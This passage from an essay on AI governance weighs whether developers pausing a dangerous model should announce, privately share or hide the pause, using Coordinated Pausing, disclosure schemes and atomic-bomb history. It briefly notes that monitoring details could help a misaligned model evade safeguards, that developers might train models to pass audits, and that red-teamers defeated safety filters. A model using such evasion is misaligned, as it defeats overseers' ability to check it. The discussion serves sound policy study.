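On these numbers, the announcement makes the world safer if at least two of the four rivals respond with care. This assumes that care lowers a rival's risk by more than hurry raises it. Someone who thinks the rivals are already cautious and could become much more reckless would assume the reverse and reach the opposite conclusion.

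A public announcement can also create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. A round of private calls can't easily do this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some complained that the letter committed nobody to anything specific. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* defended it, arguing that it was valuable partly because it created common knowledge inside the companies that executives approved of employees favouring a slowdown. An engineer who privately wants to stop may say nothing until she is sure that her colleagues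 and managers have heard the same news.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a commercial version of the same effect. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, so he has an incentive to think well of it, and a rival would give up far more by copying a pause than by copying most practices. Still, recruits, customers and journalists can't reward a pause they don't know about, and a company that urges others to slow down, as Anthropic does, can hardly set an example by pausing in secret.

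### Time for defenders

Axios reported that after the breach, Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. Utilities can use that time only if they know which capabilities they need to defend against.

Suppose the nearest rival is nine months behind the power-grid company and utilities need eight months to repair their software. If the company stays silent and the utilities start work only when the rival's model appears, the utilities are exposed for eight months. If the company announces the capability at once and the rival keeps to its schedule, the utilities finish a month before the rival's model arrives. If the announcement leads the rival to finish four months early, its model arrives in month five and the utilities are exposed for three months, which is still five months fewer than if the company had stayed silent.

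On these assumptions, a warning can never leave the utilities exposed for longer than silence would, because they start repairs on the day of the warning and the rival can't arrive before then. The warning could still do harm by attracting attackers who would otherwise never have looked at power grids. It could also fail if the utilities ignored it.

The company could start most of these repairs by phoning a few software vendors. Preparation is a good argument for a public announcement only when the people who need to act are too numerous or hard to find to contact privately, such as the owners of millions of unpatched routers.

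### Lawmakers, and the cost of being found out

Officials can act on private briefings, but legislatures and voters mostly respond to public information. Two publications from May 2026 offer some evidence of this. *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a LessWrong post, cites a New York Times report that the White House was considering vetting AI models before release, and gives the widely reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as the immediate cause. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) argued for a national strategy partly on the grounds that AI companies no longer gave the public access to their best models, an argument he could not have made if they had withheld those models in secret.

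But publicity did not give the developers or the public control over the response. By June, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, was describing a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should control access to the most powerful model. This should only partly reassure people who want publicity in order to spread power.

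Hiding a pause can also damage trust later if outsiders discover it. Suppose they think a company is equally likely to be candid about danger or not, and that a candid company would hide a pause 20% of the time, out of concern about thieves, while a less candid one would hide it 80% of the time. When outsiders discover a hidden pause, their confidence that the company is candid falls from 50% to 20%, even though the company acted cautiously by pausing. A company could reduce this loss of trust by publishing a policy in advance that it may pause without notice and will disclose the pause afterwards. If candid companies commonly did this, outsiders would learn little about a company's honesty from discovering a hidden pause.

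### What a bare announcement can do

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that a company can announce a pause without revealing much. Anthropic named no dangerous capability and said it wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wanted other companies to do the same.

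Announcing a pause without giving the reason is enough to let rivals join it and to let recruits and customers reward the company for it. Nobody can later accuse the company of hiding the pause, though they might accuse it of hiding the reason. Lawmakers also learn which company paused and when, so they can ask questions about it. The announcement doesn't help defenders, or outside scientists hoping to find a mistake that the staff missed.

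A rival that hears only that another company has paused has little reason to join and give up its own progress, although getting rivals to join seems like the easiest benefit to gain from an unexplained announcement. Saying that the power grid is at risk would give rivals a reason, but it would also tell attackers where to look. It may be better for the company to disclose a fault in its own methods. "Our safety training stopped working as the model grew" would worry any rival that trains its models in a similar way, without telling attackers anything about power grids.

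## The case for telling only some people, or telling only part

A public statement about the power-grid model reaches software vendors and attackers on the same day, but a developer can call the vendors without alerting the attackers. Vendors, rivals and regulators also need different information, so a developer can limit who hears about a pause, how much they hear, or both. How well this works depends on whether the people it tells keep quiet, and on what would make rivals stop without public scrutiny.

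### A pause that spreads from one developer to the others

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023, contains a detailed plan for telling rivals. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops training and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and stops publishing related research.
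3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, guards it more closely against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In the third step, the developer could email its rivals, post the news publicly, or tell an auditor, industry body or regulator, which would pass it on. The ban on publishing related research is meant to stop other people from quickly building similar models. Alaga and Schuett were less sure that developers should also stop the research itself. They also wanted participants not to release the weights of frontier models, since nobody can restrict access to a model once people have downloaded it.

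The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who passes on the news and who can make the others stop.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | What makes them stop | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer, under a contract | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
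| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all of them hire | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The law, backed by fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the only version that depends on publicity, because public pressure is its only way to make developers comply. Alaga and Schuett liked this version least. They thought that money, prestige or national interest could outweigh public pressure, and that a single developer that didn't take part might cause severe harm. They found the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what was feasible, and they eventually wanted a legal requirement. A developer that tells only its rivals about a pause gives up public pressure, so it needs a contract or a law to make them comply.

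Contracts have weaknesses too. A developer can break one and pay the penalty, although tying the penalty to revenue might make that too expensive. It can also train a model to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor saw. OpenAI's documentation showed that the version of GPT-4 that auditors tested was not identical to the one it released. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a developer could come out of a pause with a sudden jump in ability.

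Alaga and Schuett were cautiously optimistic about overcoming these obstacles, but acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence yet for the plan's benefits. They cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the second step, but little evidence about the third, in which a company stops work because a competitor's model failed a test.

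### When a circle of rivals looks like a cartel

*Coordinated Pausing* treats antitrust law as the most worrying legal obstacle. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. If the leading companies in an industry privately agree to hold back their products, they look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. The paper warns that if US courts find such a scheme anticompetitive, they may not accept its public benefit as a defence.

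To get around this, the paper suggests that each developer could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. Developers could also warn each other about a dangerous capability without mentioning any plan to pause, or a third party could carry the warning. But these precautions leave out some of the most useful information. A rival that hears only that a model failed its tests doesn't know whether it would be pausing alone.

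An industry body could act as the third party. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett proposed that the Forum require members to report failed tests to it and to pause when it told them another member's model had failed. Each company would then have an agreement with the Forum rather than with its competitors. They imagined this would avoid the antitrust problem, but they are not antitrust experts and recommended getting a legal opinion. Under such a rule, news of a failure could stay among the members.

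A cartel can also form by deception. If everyone stops at once, the leader keeps its lead, so a leading developer might fake a failed test to hold its competitors back. If developers can choose between auditors, a developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up. The paper's remedies for a dishonest leader are transparent testing and whistleblower protection, both of which let more people learn the secret.

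### Telling defenders first

The power-grid company may care more about getting the software repaired than about stopping its rivals. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes. Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a scheme from 2024, adapts this custom to AI capabilities that could serve both attackers and defenders.

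The process starts with a finder, who may work for the developer or be an independent researcher. The finder sends evidence of the capability to a coordinator, a clearing house within the US government. The coordinator picks out the noteworthy reports and passes them to defenders. Defenders are mainly the government agencies responsible for the area under threat, but can include AI companies and the firms that supply computing power. The public hears last, so that defenders have as much time as possible.

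For the power-grid company, this would mean reporting the test result to the coordinator, which would alert the agencies responsible for energy and cybersecurity. The agencies and the company could then use the model that had caused the alarm to find flaws. The company wouldn't have to pause, and its rivals wouldn't need to know. But AI companies can be defenders too, so a coordinator that consulted widely might tell the firms the company wanted to keep the news from.

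The scheme would also need a clear definition of a dual-use capability. Without one, some developers might swamp the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid liability. Others might report too little, fearing that the law wouldn't protect them if a report fell outside its scope.

Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once the vendor has repaired it and its customers have updated. But a model that can attack power grids may also be able to attack water systems, so no single repair makes the news safe to publish. The coordinator would have to choose a date by guessing when another developer is likely to reach the same capability, because secrecy has little benefit after that.

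### What developers must already tell officials

The law already requires some private reporting. Under SB 53, developers must submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use every quarter, and New York's RAISE Act requires the same, as Charnock and colleagues note. By contrast, SB 53 makes public each developer's general framework for assessing and reducing risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

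The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a report on each model, including how the developer uses it internally. Charnock and colleagues class this as private reporting to regulators. The code gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

None of these duties seems to depend on whether a developer has paused. If the power-grid company stopped training the day after sending a quarterly summary, California might not hear about it for three months. If no employees were using the half-trained model, a summary about internal use might never mention it. An alarming test result isn't obviously an "incident" either, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use of AI changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Those reports would probably show when a developer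 withheld a model that staff were already using, but they could miss a training pause.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

China and the US also agreed at a September summit to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

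US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that by November the US and China would alert each other to serious incidents involving their models and compare how they test models before release. He did not commit to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China AI channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) give the channel one sentence each and set no rule about what must stay confidential.

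The channel would be most useful if a model had escaped and were attacking computers in the other country. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A prompt call might prevent that. A pause is different because the developer has stopped before anything went wrong. If an American company's pause were discussed on a call, the Chinese government would learn that the capability was feasible and perhaps who had it, while the American public might know neither.

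### Reporting only that a threshold was passed

A developer can also limit what it says, for example by reporting only that a model crossed a danger threshold and not its score, as Shevlane and colleagues suggest.

Suppose a hacking test has a maximum score of 100 and a danger threshold of 50. The power-grid model scores 52, and a rival's best model scores 45. If the company publishes its score, the rival learns that it is only 7 points behind. If the company says only "above 50", the rival knows just that it is somewhere between 5 and 55 points behind. In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, news that a race is close can lead the racers to cut safety, so the vague report is safer here. If the company's model had scored 95, publishing the exact score might have been safer, because it would have shown the rival that cutting safety was unlikely to win it the race.

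The company would need to decide in advance how much detail to report and stick to that rule. If it published exact scores only when it was far ahead, everyone could infer from a vague report that the race was close.

A vague report also makes a coordinated pause harder to carry out. Under the plan, rivals would pause "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett suggested judging similarity by features such as architecture, size, training data and computing power, but left the definition open. A rival that knows only that some model failed can't tell whether its own is similar. It would have to stop everything or ask for details that the developer wants to protect. A mutual auditor could compare the two models and tell the rival only whether to stop, which may be the best reason to prefer that version.

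### What developers could publish about their internal models

Charnock and colleagues looked in more detail at what developers could reveal about the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research. They listed questions in four categories and considered the risks of answering each.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Main risks | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether hacking skill has jumped beyond that of public models | Competitors may learn about a new training run early, or put more of their own computing into AI research | Tell auditors and regulators first, and publish later or in summary |
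| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Competitors may copy the company's working methods, and critics may object to the lack of oversight | Describe tasks publicly in general terms and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models and tests that monitoring | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn how to get around the safeguards | Describe training methods publicly but share sensitive details of monitoring in private |
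| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | The company may avoid looking for problems that it would have to disclose | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

They thought four disclosures would offer the most benefit for the least burden. Developers would say which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they plan to respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews. The full list has no question about whether the developer has paused, though a developer could say when it would pause as part of its plan for responding to worrying behaviour.

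Telling a small group in confidence has already exposed mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government AI institutes access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The institutes found ways to defeat the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. These examples suggest a handful of outsiders with good access can help a great deal, though they don't show how much more the thousands Kokotajlo wanted would have found.

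### Publishing late

Some information that would help rivals today will be of little use to them in six months. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell auditors and regulators first how an internal model is related to public ones, and publish those details after a short delay. A developer could do the same with a pause, giving a regulator a dated account on the day it stops and publishing that account later, so that nobody could accuse it of inventing the pause afterwards.

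The risk of waiting depends on how close the rivals are. If the nearest one is nine months from building its own power-grid model, a three-month delay leaves it six months to hear the news and stop. With a ten-month delay, it would learn of the danger a month after building the model. A delay also protects utilities only if somebody warns the software vendors in the meantime.

### Pausing on a schedule

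A developer could also make pauses so routine that they reveal very little. Anthropic's new waiting period comes closest to this in practice, although hiding discoveries is not part of the stated plan. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei called the waiting period a small first step towards a speed limit, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

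If a company always waits 14 days, outsiders learn nothing about danger from seeing it wait, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Staff could use the time to investigate an alarming test result without anyone outside noticing.

A wait that ran over would suggest that a model is dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability. With a 14-day wait, 60 of those 100 need more time, and so do 90 of the other 900, for ordinary reasons. An observer who sees a wait run over should then think there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose that with a 60-day wait, only 10 dangerous models and 9 others run over. The longer wait hides 90 dangerous models instead of 40, but a model that does run over now has about a 53% chance of being dangerous.

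Long waits are expensive because a developer has to apply them to its harmless models too. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, and The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of competitive and investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate for slowing self-improvement. Two weeks may also be too short to conceal a serious investigation.

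This kind of wait would not have helped the power-grid company either, because it found the danger halfway through training. Anthropic's waiting period begins when training ends, and it restricts only one use of the new model. To hide a training pause, a developer would need to schedule stops during training, and its rivals would have to believe that it made them every time. Anthropic's one-off delay in November did not provide that cover.

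### Leaks and trust

Every additional person who hears about a pause might leak it. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the news during the pause, the risk of a leak is about 10% with five software vendors and 33% with 20 recipients, and a leak is almost certain with 200. Limited disclosure therefore works best when a few recipients can provide most of the benefit, as the vendors of power-grid software might.

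The recipients also differ in how well they can protect a secret. Alaga and Schuett pointed out that auditors are unlikely to have the defences of a leading AI company. A mutual auditor would be an especially attractive target because it would know about every developer's failed tests. If a foreign intelligence service reads the auditor's email, it learns about the capability while the public and most defenders still don't know.

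People outside the circle also have to trust those inside it about what happened. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that a developer could understate the risks, and that its report is hard to check without access to its models. They thought developers had only weak incentives to mislead, partly because others can compare later claims with the developers' published frameworks. But if a developer's summary is confidential, only regulators can compare it with the framework, and everyone else has to trust both the developer and the regulator.

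Confidentiality may still be necessary for honest reporting, since companies that fear embarrassment are less willing to let reviewers in. Outside evaluators who work within a company, as some now do at Anthropic, could confirm more than a written report shows. A regulator could also publish the number of pauses each year without naming the developers. But with only five frontier developers, a thief who read that one had paused would still have a one-in-five chance of guessing which, and would now know there was something worth stealing.

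## What secrecy and disclosure did for the atomic bomb

Wiener's remark about the value of knowing that something is feasible and Kokotajlo's case for publicity both draw on the history of the atomic bomb. That history lends support to both because a country needs three things to build a bomb: reason to believe that one is possible, a method, and the uranium and factories to carry it out. News that someone else has succeeded supplies only the first. The Soviet Union got the three at different times and from different places, so historians can at least argue about how much each mattered.

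### Szilard's request and the French refusal

The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he reached England as a refugee from the Nazis. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, traces what he did to keep the idea from them. Szilard took out a patent and persuaded the British government to make it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the form he then had in mind.

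Szilard was living in New York when news of uranium fission arrived there in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

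On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he urged that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. But he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

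German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that week. The Columbia physicists had just made the same discovery as the French, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme in which laboratories would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

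Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart found several reasons:

- He believed in open science on principle.
- He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
- If others published first, the French group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
- Private copies would probably leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists surely knew about chain reactions anyway.
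- An American press release had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already published the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

On 22 April his group published an estimate that made a chain reaction look likely. In Britain a physicist warned the government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Weart thinks the paper led to official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is the best evidence in the bomb's history that information about feasibility can start a race, and it dates from before any government had decided whether to pursue a bomb.

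Szilard proposed limiting disclosure to a circle of friendly rivals, and one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Weart suggests that the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The plan was also less demanding than a pause, because scientists could continue their experiments and had only to delay publishing the results. Joliot-Curie still thought that was too much to ask.

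### What American silence hid, and what it gave away

Szilard went on withholding his own work, and in 1940 he persuaded others to do the same. Fermi had measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would suit a nuclear reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was very rare and which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The figure was a detail of method, and it stayed valuable long after everybody knew that physicists were studying chain reactions.

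In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing result because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a scientific committee to write to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. It let harmless papers through, circulated sensitive ones privately, and promised their authors eventual publication with the original dates. The government had no part in the arrangement. Physicists who had rejected the idea of withholding papers a year earlier accepted it while German troops were overrunning France.

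Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had been trying without success to get nuclear research restarted after the German invasion. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

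Flerov's letter is often used to show how secrecy can reveal what it is meant to hide, but the letter may have changed nothing. The reviewer thought it unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself, because spies had already brought Moscow better evidence. Published research had also prompted similar appeals before publication stopped. In February 1941, Maslov cited recent papers, most of them from abroad, to argue for military use of atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet officials could ignore physicists' appeals whether they were based on foreign papers or on the absence of them.

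### Four years of knowing

Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet leaders had assumed nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future until secret reports from abroad suggested otherwise. *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes what the leaders did with those reports. The table follows Holloway's account, except for the date of the bomb description, which comes from The New York Review of Books.

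| Date | What Soviet leaders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | A secret British report had found a bomb feasible within a few years | Nothing |
| By September 1942 | Germany was doing some work on a bomb | Stalin ordered a research project, which began slowly |
| By June 1945 | A spy had supplied a detailed description of an American bomb | The project's leaders had asked in May for 400 more staff |
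| July 1945 | Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon | They issued no decree |
| August 1945 | An American bomb destroyed Hiroshima | Two weeks later Stalin ordered a crash programme |

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of the Soviet bomb project, read the British report in late 1942. He wrote that very good physicists had produced it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. The report should have been enough to settle whether a bomb was feasible, yet by Holloway's estimate the project had only about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945.

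Holloway gives two reasons the report had little effect at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon three years away was no use. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also found his British spies' material so good that he suspected a trap. The war makes this a poor test of how a government at peace would respond. But Beria's suspicion shows that a rival who steals a secret may not believe it, and a public demonstration removes that doubt.

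### Whether to tell Stalin

Some of the people building the bomb wanted to tell the Soviet Union before using it. Bohr argued for this to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 but persuaded neither. He expected other countries to build bombs eventually whatever the West did, and he thought approaching the Soviets early could lead governments to treat the weapon as a common threat and agree to control it. He feared that if Stalin discovered the project himself, Stalin would trust his allies less and race harder. Bohr also wanted countries to be more open with each other in general, because otherwise none could be sure that another was keeping an agreement.

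In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. The committee thought Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years even if the United States kept all of it secret. It recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use in war, as a first step towards international control.

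The committee also saw a good argument for not revealing the bomb at all if control was out of reach. Other countries would enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that a bomb worked, while the United States could extend its lead. This is close to the case for a secret pause, except that the committee expected American work to continue. Its advice on disclosure depended on whether other countries would agree to restraint, as does the advice people now give AI developers.

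The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, recommended telling Stalin that the United States had been working on it. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told him only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary heard him say "Thank you", and Stalin's interpreter saw only a nod. In their memoirs, three Soviet participants recalled Stalin saying afterwards either that they must speed up their own project or that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace.

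Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research, but he came to disagree and thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thinks Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice, because telling Stalin what he already knew might have made relations after the war less hostile. He admits that Stalin might also have taken it as a threat. Truman never had the conversation, so nobody can know how Stalin would have responded.

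### What Hiroshima changed

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. It appeared in Soviet documents as "Problem Number One". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity, in a country that had lost about 26 million people in the war.

Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, which made Stalin more confident that he could build one. It also increased his need for one. According to Holloway, the bombing's timing and destructiveness surprised him. He didn't expect war soon, but he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

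In the earlier crash-programme example, a rival that put the probability of feasibility at 0.3 stayed out. Suppose that seeing someone else use the weapon raises the value of having it from 25 to 60, while the programme still costs 10. The rival now expects to gain 60 × 0.3 − 10 = 8, so it starts work, although its estimate of feasibility hasn't changed. Someone who watched only its behaviour might wrongly conclude that it started because it had learned the weapon was feasible.

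### What German physicists made of the news

Farm Hall comes closer to isolating the effect of learning that a bomb was feasible. The British held ten German scientists at this country house near Cambridge from July 1945 to January 1946, including Werner Heisenberg, the most prestigious physicist in the German uranium project. Hidden microphones picked up their conversations, and staff translated them on the spot for a few senior British and American officials (Europhysics News, 2007).

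The German nuclear physicists held at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August. The British officer's report in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* describes them as "completely staggered". At first they suspected the news was a bluff to make Japan surrender, and Heisenberg thought some amateur had fooled the Americans. A second broadcast that evening convinced them it was true, but when they began discussing how such a bomb could work, Heisenberg was unclear on a basic point.

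About a week later, Heisenberg gave the others a much better account in a lecture. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* compares his argument to one that refugee physicists in Britain had found in 1940. It also quotes Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos and who concluded that Heisenberg had not known critical information during the war and "could have derived the information if he had tried."

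In Bethe's interpretation, Heisenberg had been able to solve the problem for years, and the news that somebody had solved it gave him a reason to try. Wiener described this effect, and in Heisenberg's case it took days. But there are several other explanations.

Gottstein explains that by 1941 Heisenberg had already concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, and that neither Germany nor, probably, its enemies could build one during the war. The news of Hiroshima therefore mainly corrected his view of what was practical. The prisoners could also read newspapers, which printed further details that week, and no comparison group of equally able physicists worked on the problem without hearing the news.

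Their motives are also hard to determine. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the answer all along and hid it from the Nazis. Holloway describes an intermediate view, in which Heisenberg never made the effort because he wasn't eager to build a bomb. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* argues more harshly that the prisoners had believed they were far ahead and, after Hiroshima, made up a self-serving story to explain their failure. Historians can't check the translations either, because the British reused the discs and erased the German originals, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016).

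Giving a good lecture on the bomb is also much easier than building one. Horst Korsching, one of the younger prisoners, said on the first evening that the Americans had shown they could cooperate on a tremendous scale and that this would have been impossible in Germany, according to the Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*. The Farm Hall transcripts therefore give some evidence that news of success can shorten the search for a method, but none about how soon a rival could use it.

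Germany may support the case for secrecy better than the Soviet Union does. Holloway notes that the British report reached Washington and Moscow but never the Germans. The Nazi authorities accepted Heisenberg's view that a bomb was out of reach, and no spy corrected them. If the British and Americans had announced in 1941 that they thought a bomb feasible, Germany might have tried much harder. It might still have failed for lack of resources, but it was a capable rival that stayed out of the race partly because it didn't know what others had concluded.

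### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government released a book-length account of how it had made the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. Officials had planned something like it well before the bomb was ready. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes a letter of September 1944 in which two of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the Secretary of War that the government would need to release the essential scientific facts once anyone had used the bomb. In his preface, Smyth justified the disclosure on the grounds that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed.

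The military had a different reason. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted a clear line between what its thousands of staff could and could not discuss. He expected newspapers to work out the general picture anyway, so he allowed that into the book and guarded the details. Historian Michael Gordin said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that the censors' rule was to release only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years.

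One or two years is a large part of a race that took four. Gordin thinks the Smyth Report and other public material helped the Soviet project greatly. Soviet managers could learn from the report roughly what plants to build and in what order, and factory workers could use it as a basic manual. The Soviet government translated and widely distributed the report, but only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the roughly 1,000 pages of stolen documents, and they had to sign a promise not to share them. A public document can be more useful to a rival than a better secret one, because the rival can give it to everybody who needs it.

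The book also shows how hard it is to take back part of a disclosure. The first printing mentioned that an unexpected problem had nearly stopped the American reactors from working, and the project's staff cut the sentence from the next edition. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence in the Russian translation, although its translators had relied mainly on the later edition. They had evidently compared the two editions, and the cut drew their attention to a sentence the Americans regretted publishing, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

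### Stimson's offer to stop

On 11 September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, sent Truman a memorandum that is the closest thing in this history to a proposal for a joint pause. He suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly, after discussing the idea with the British. The United States might offer to stop improving and making bombs if both countries agreed to do the same. It might also offer to lock away the bombs it already had.

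Stimson thought that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with the weapon conspicuously on their hip. He didn't propose handing over the method first, and he didn't explain how anyone would check that the others had stopped. Opponents could fairly ask what the United States would get in return for giving up its lead.

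Truman's cabinet discussed the idea, but the government never made the offer in that form, so the history doesn't show whether a public offer to stop would have worked. Holloway found that Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussions about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, although they agreed in December to set up a United Nations commission. By the time negotiations opened in June, Stalin's programme had been running for ten months, and he suspected that international control was a plan to preserve the American monopoly.

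### How much each kind of help was worth

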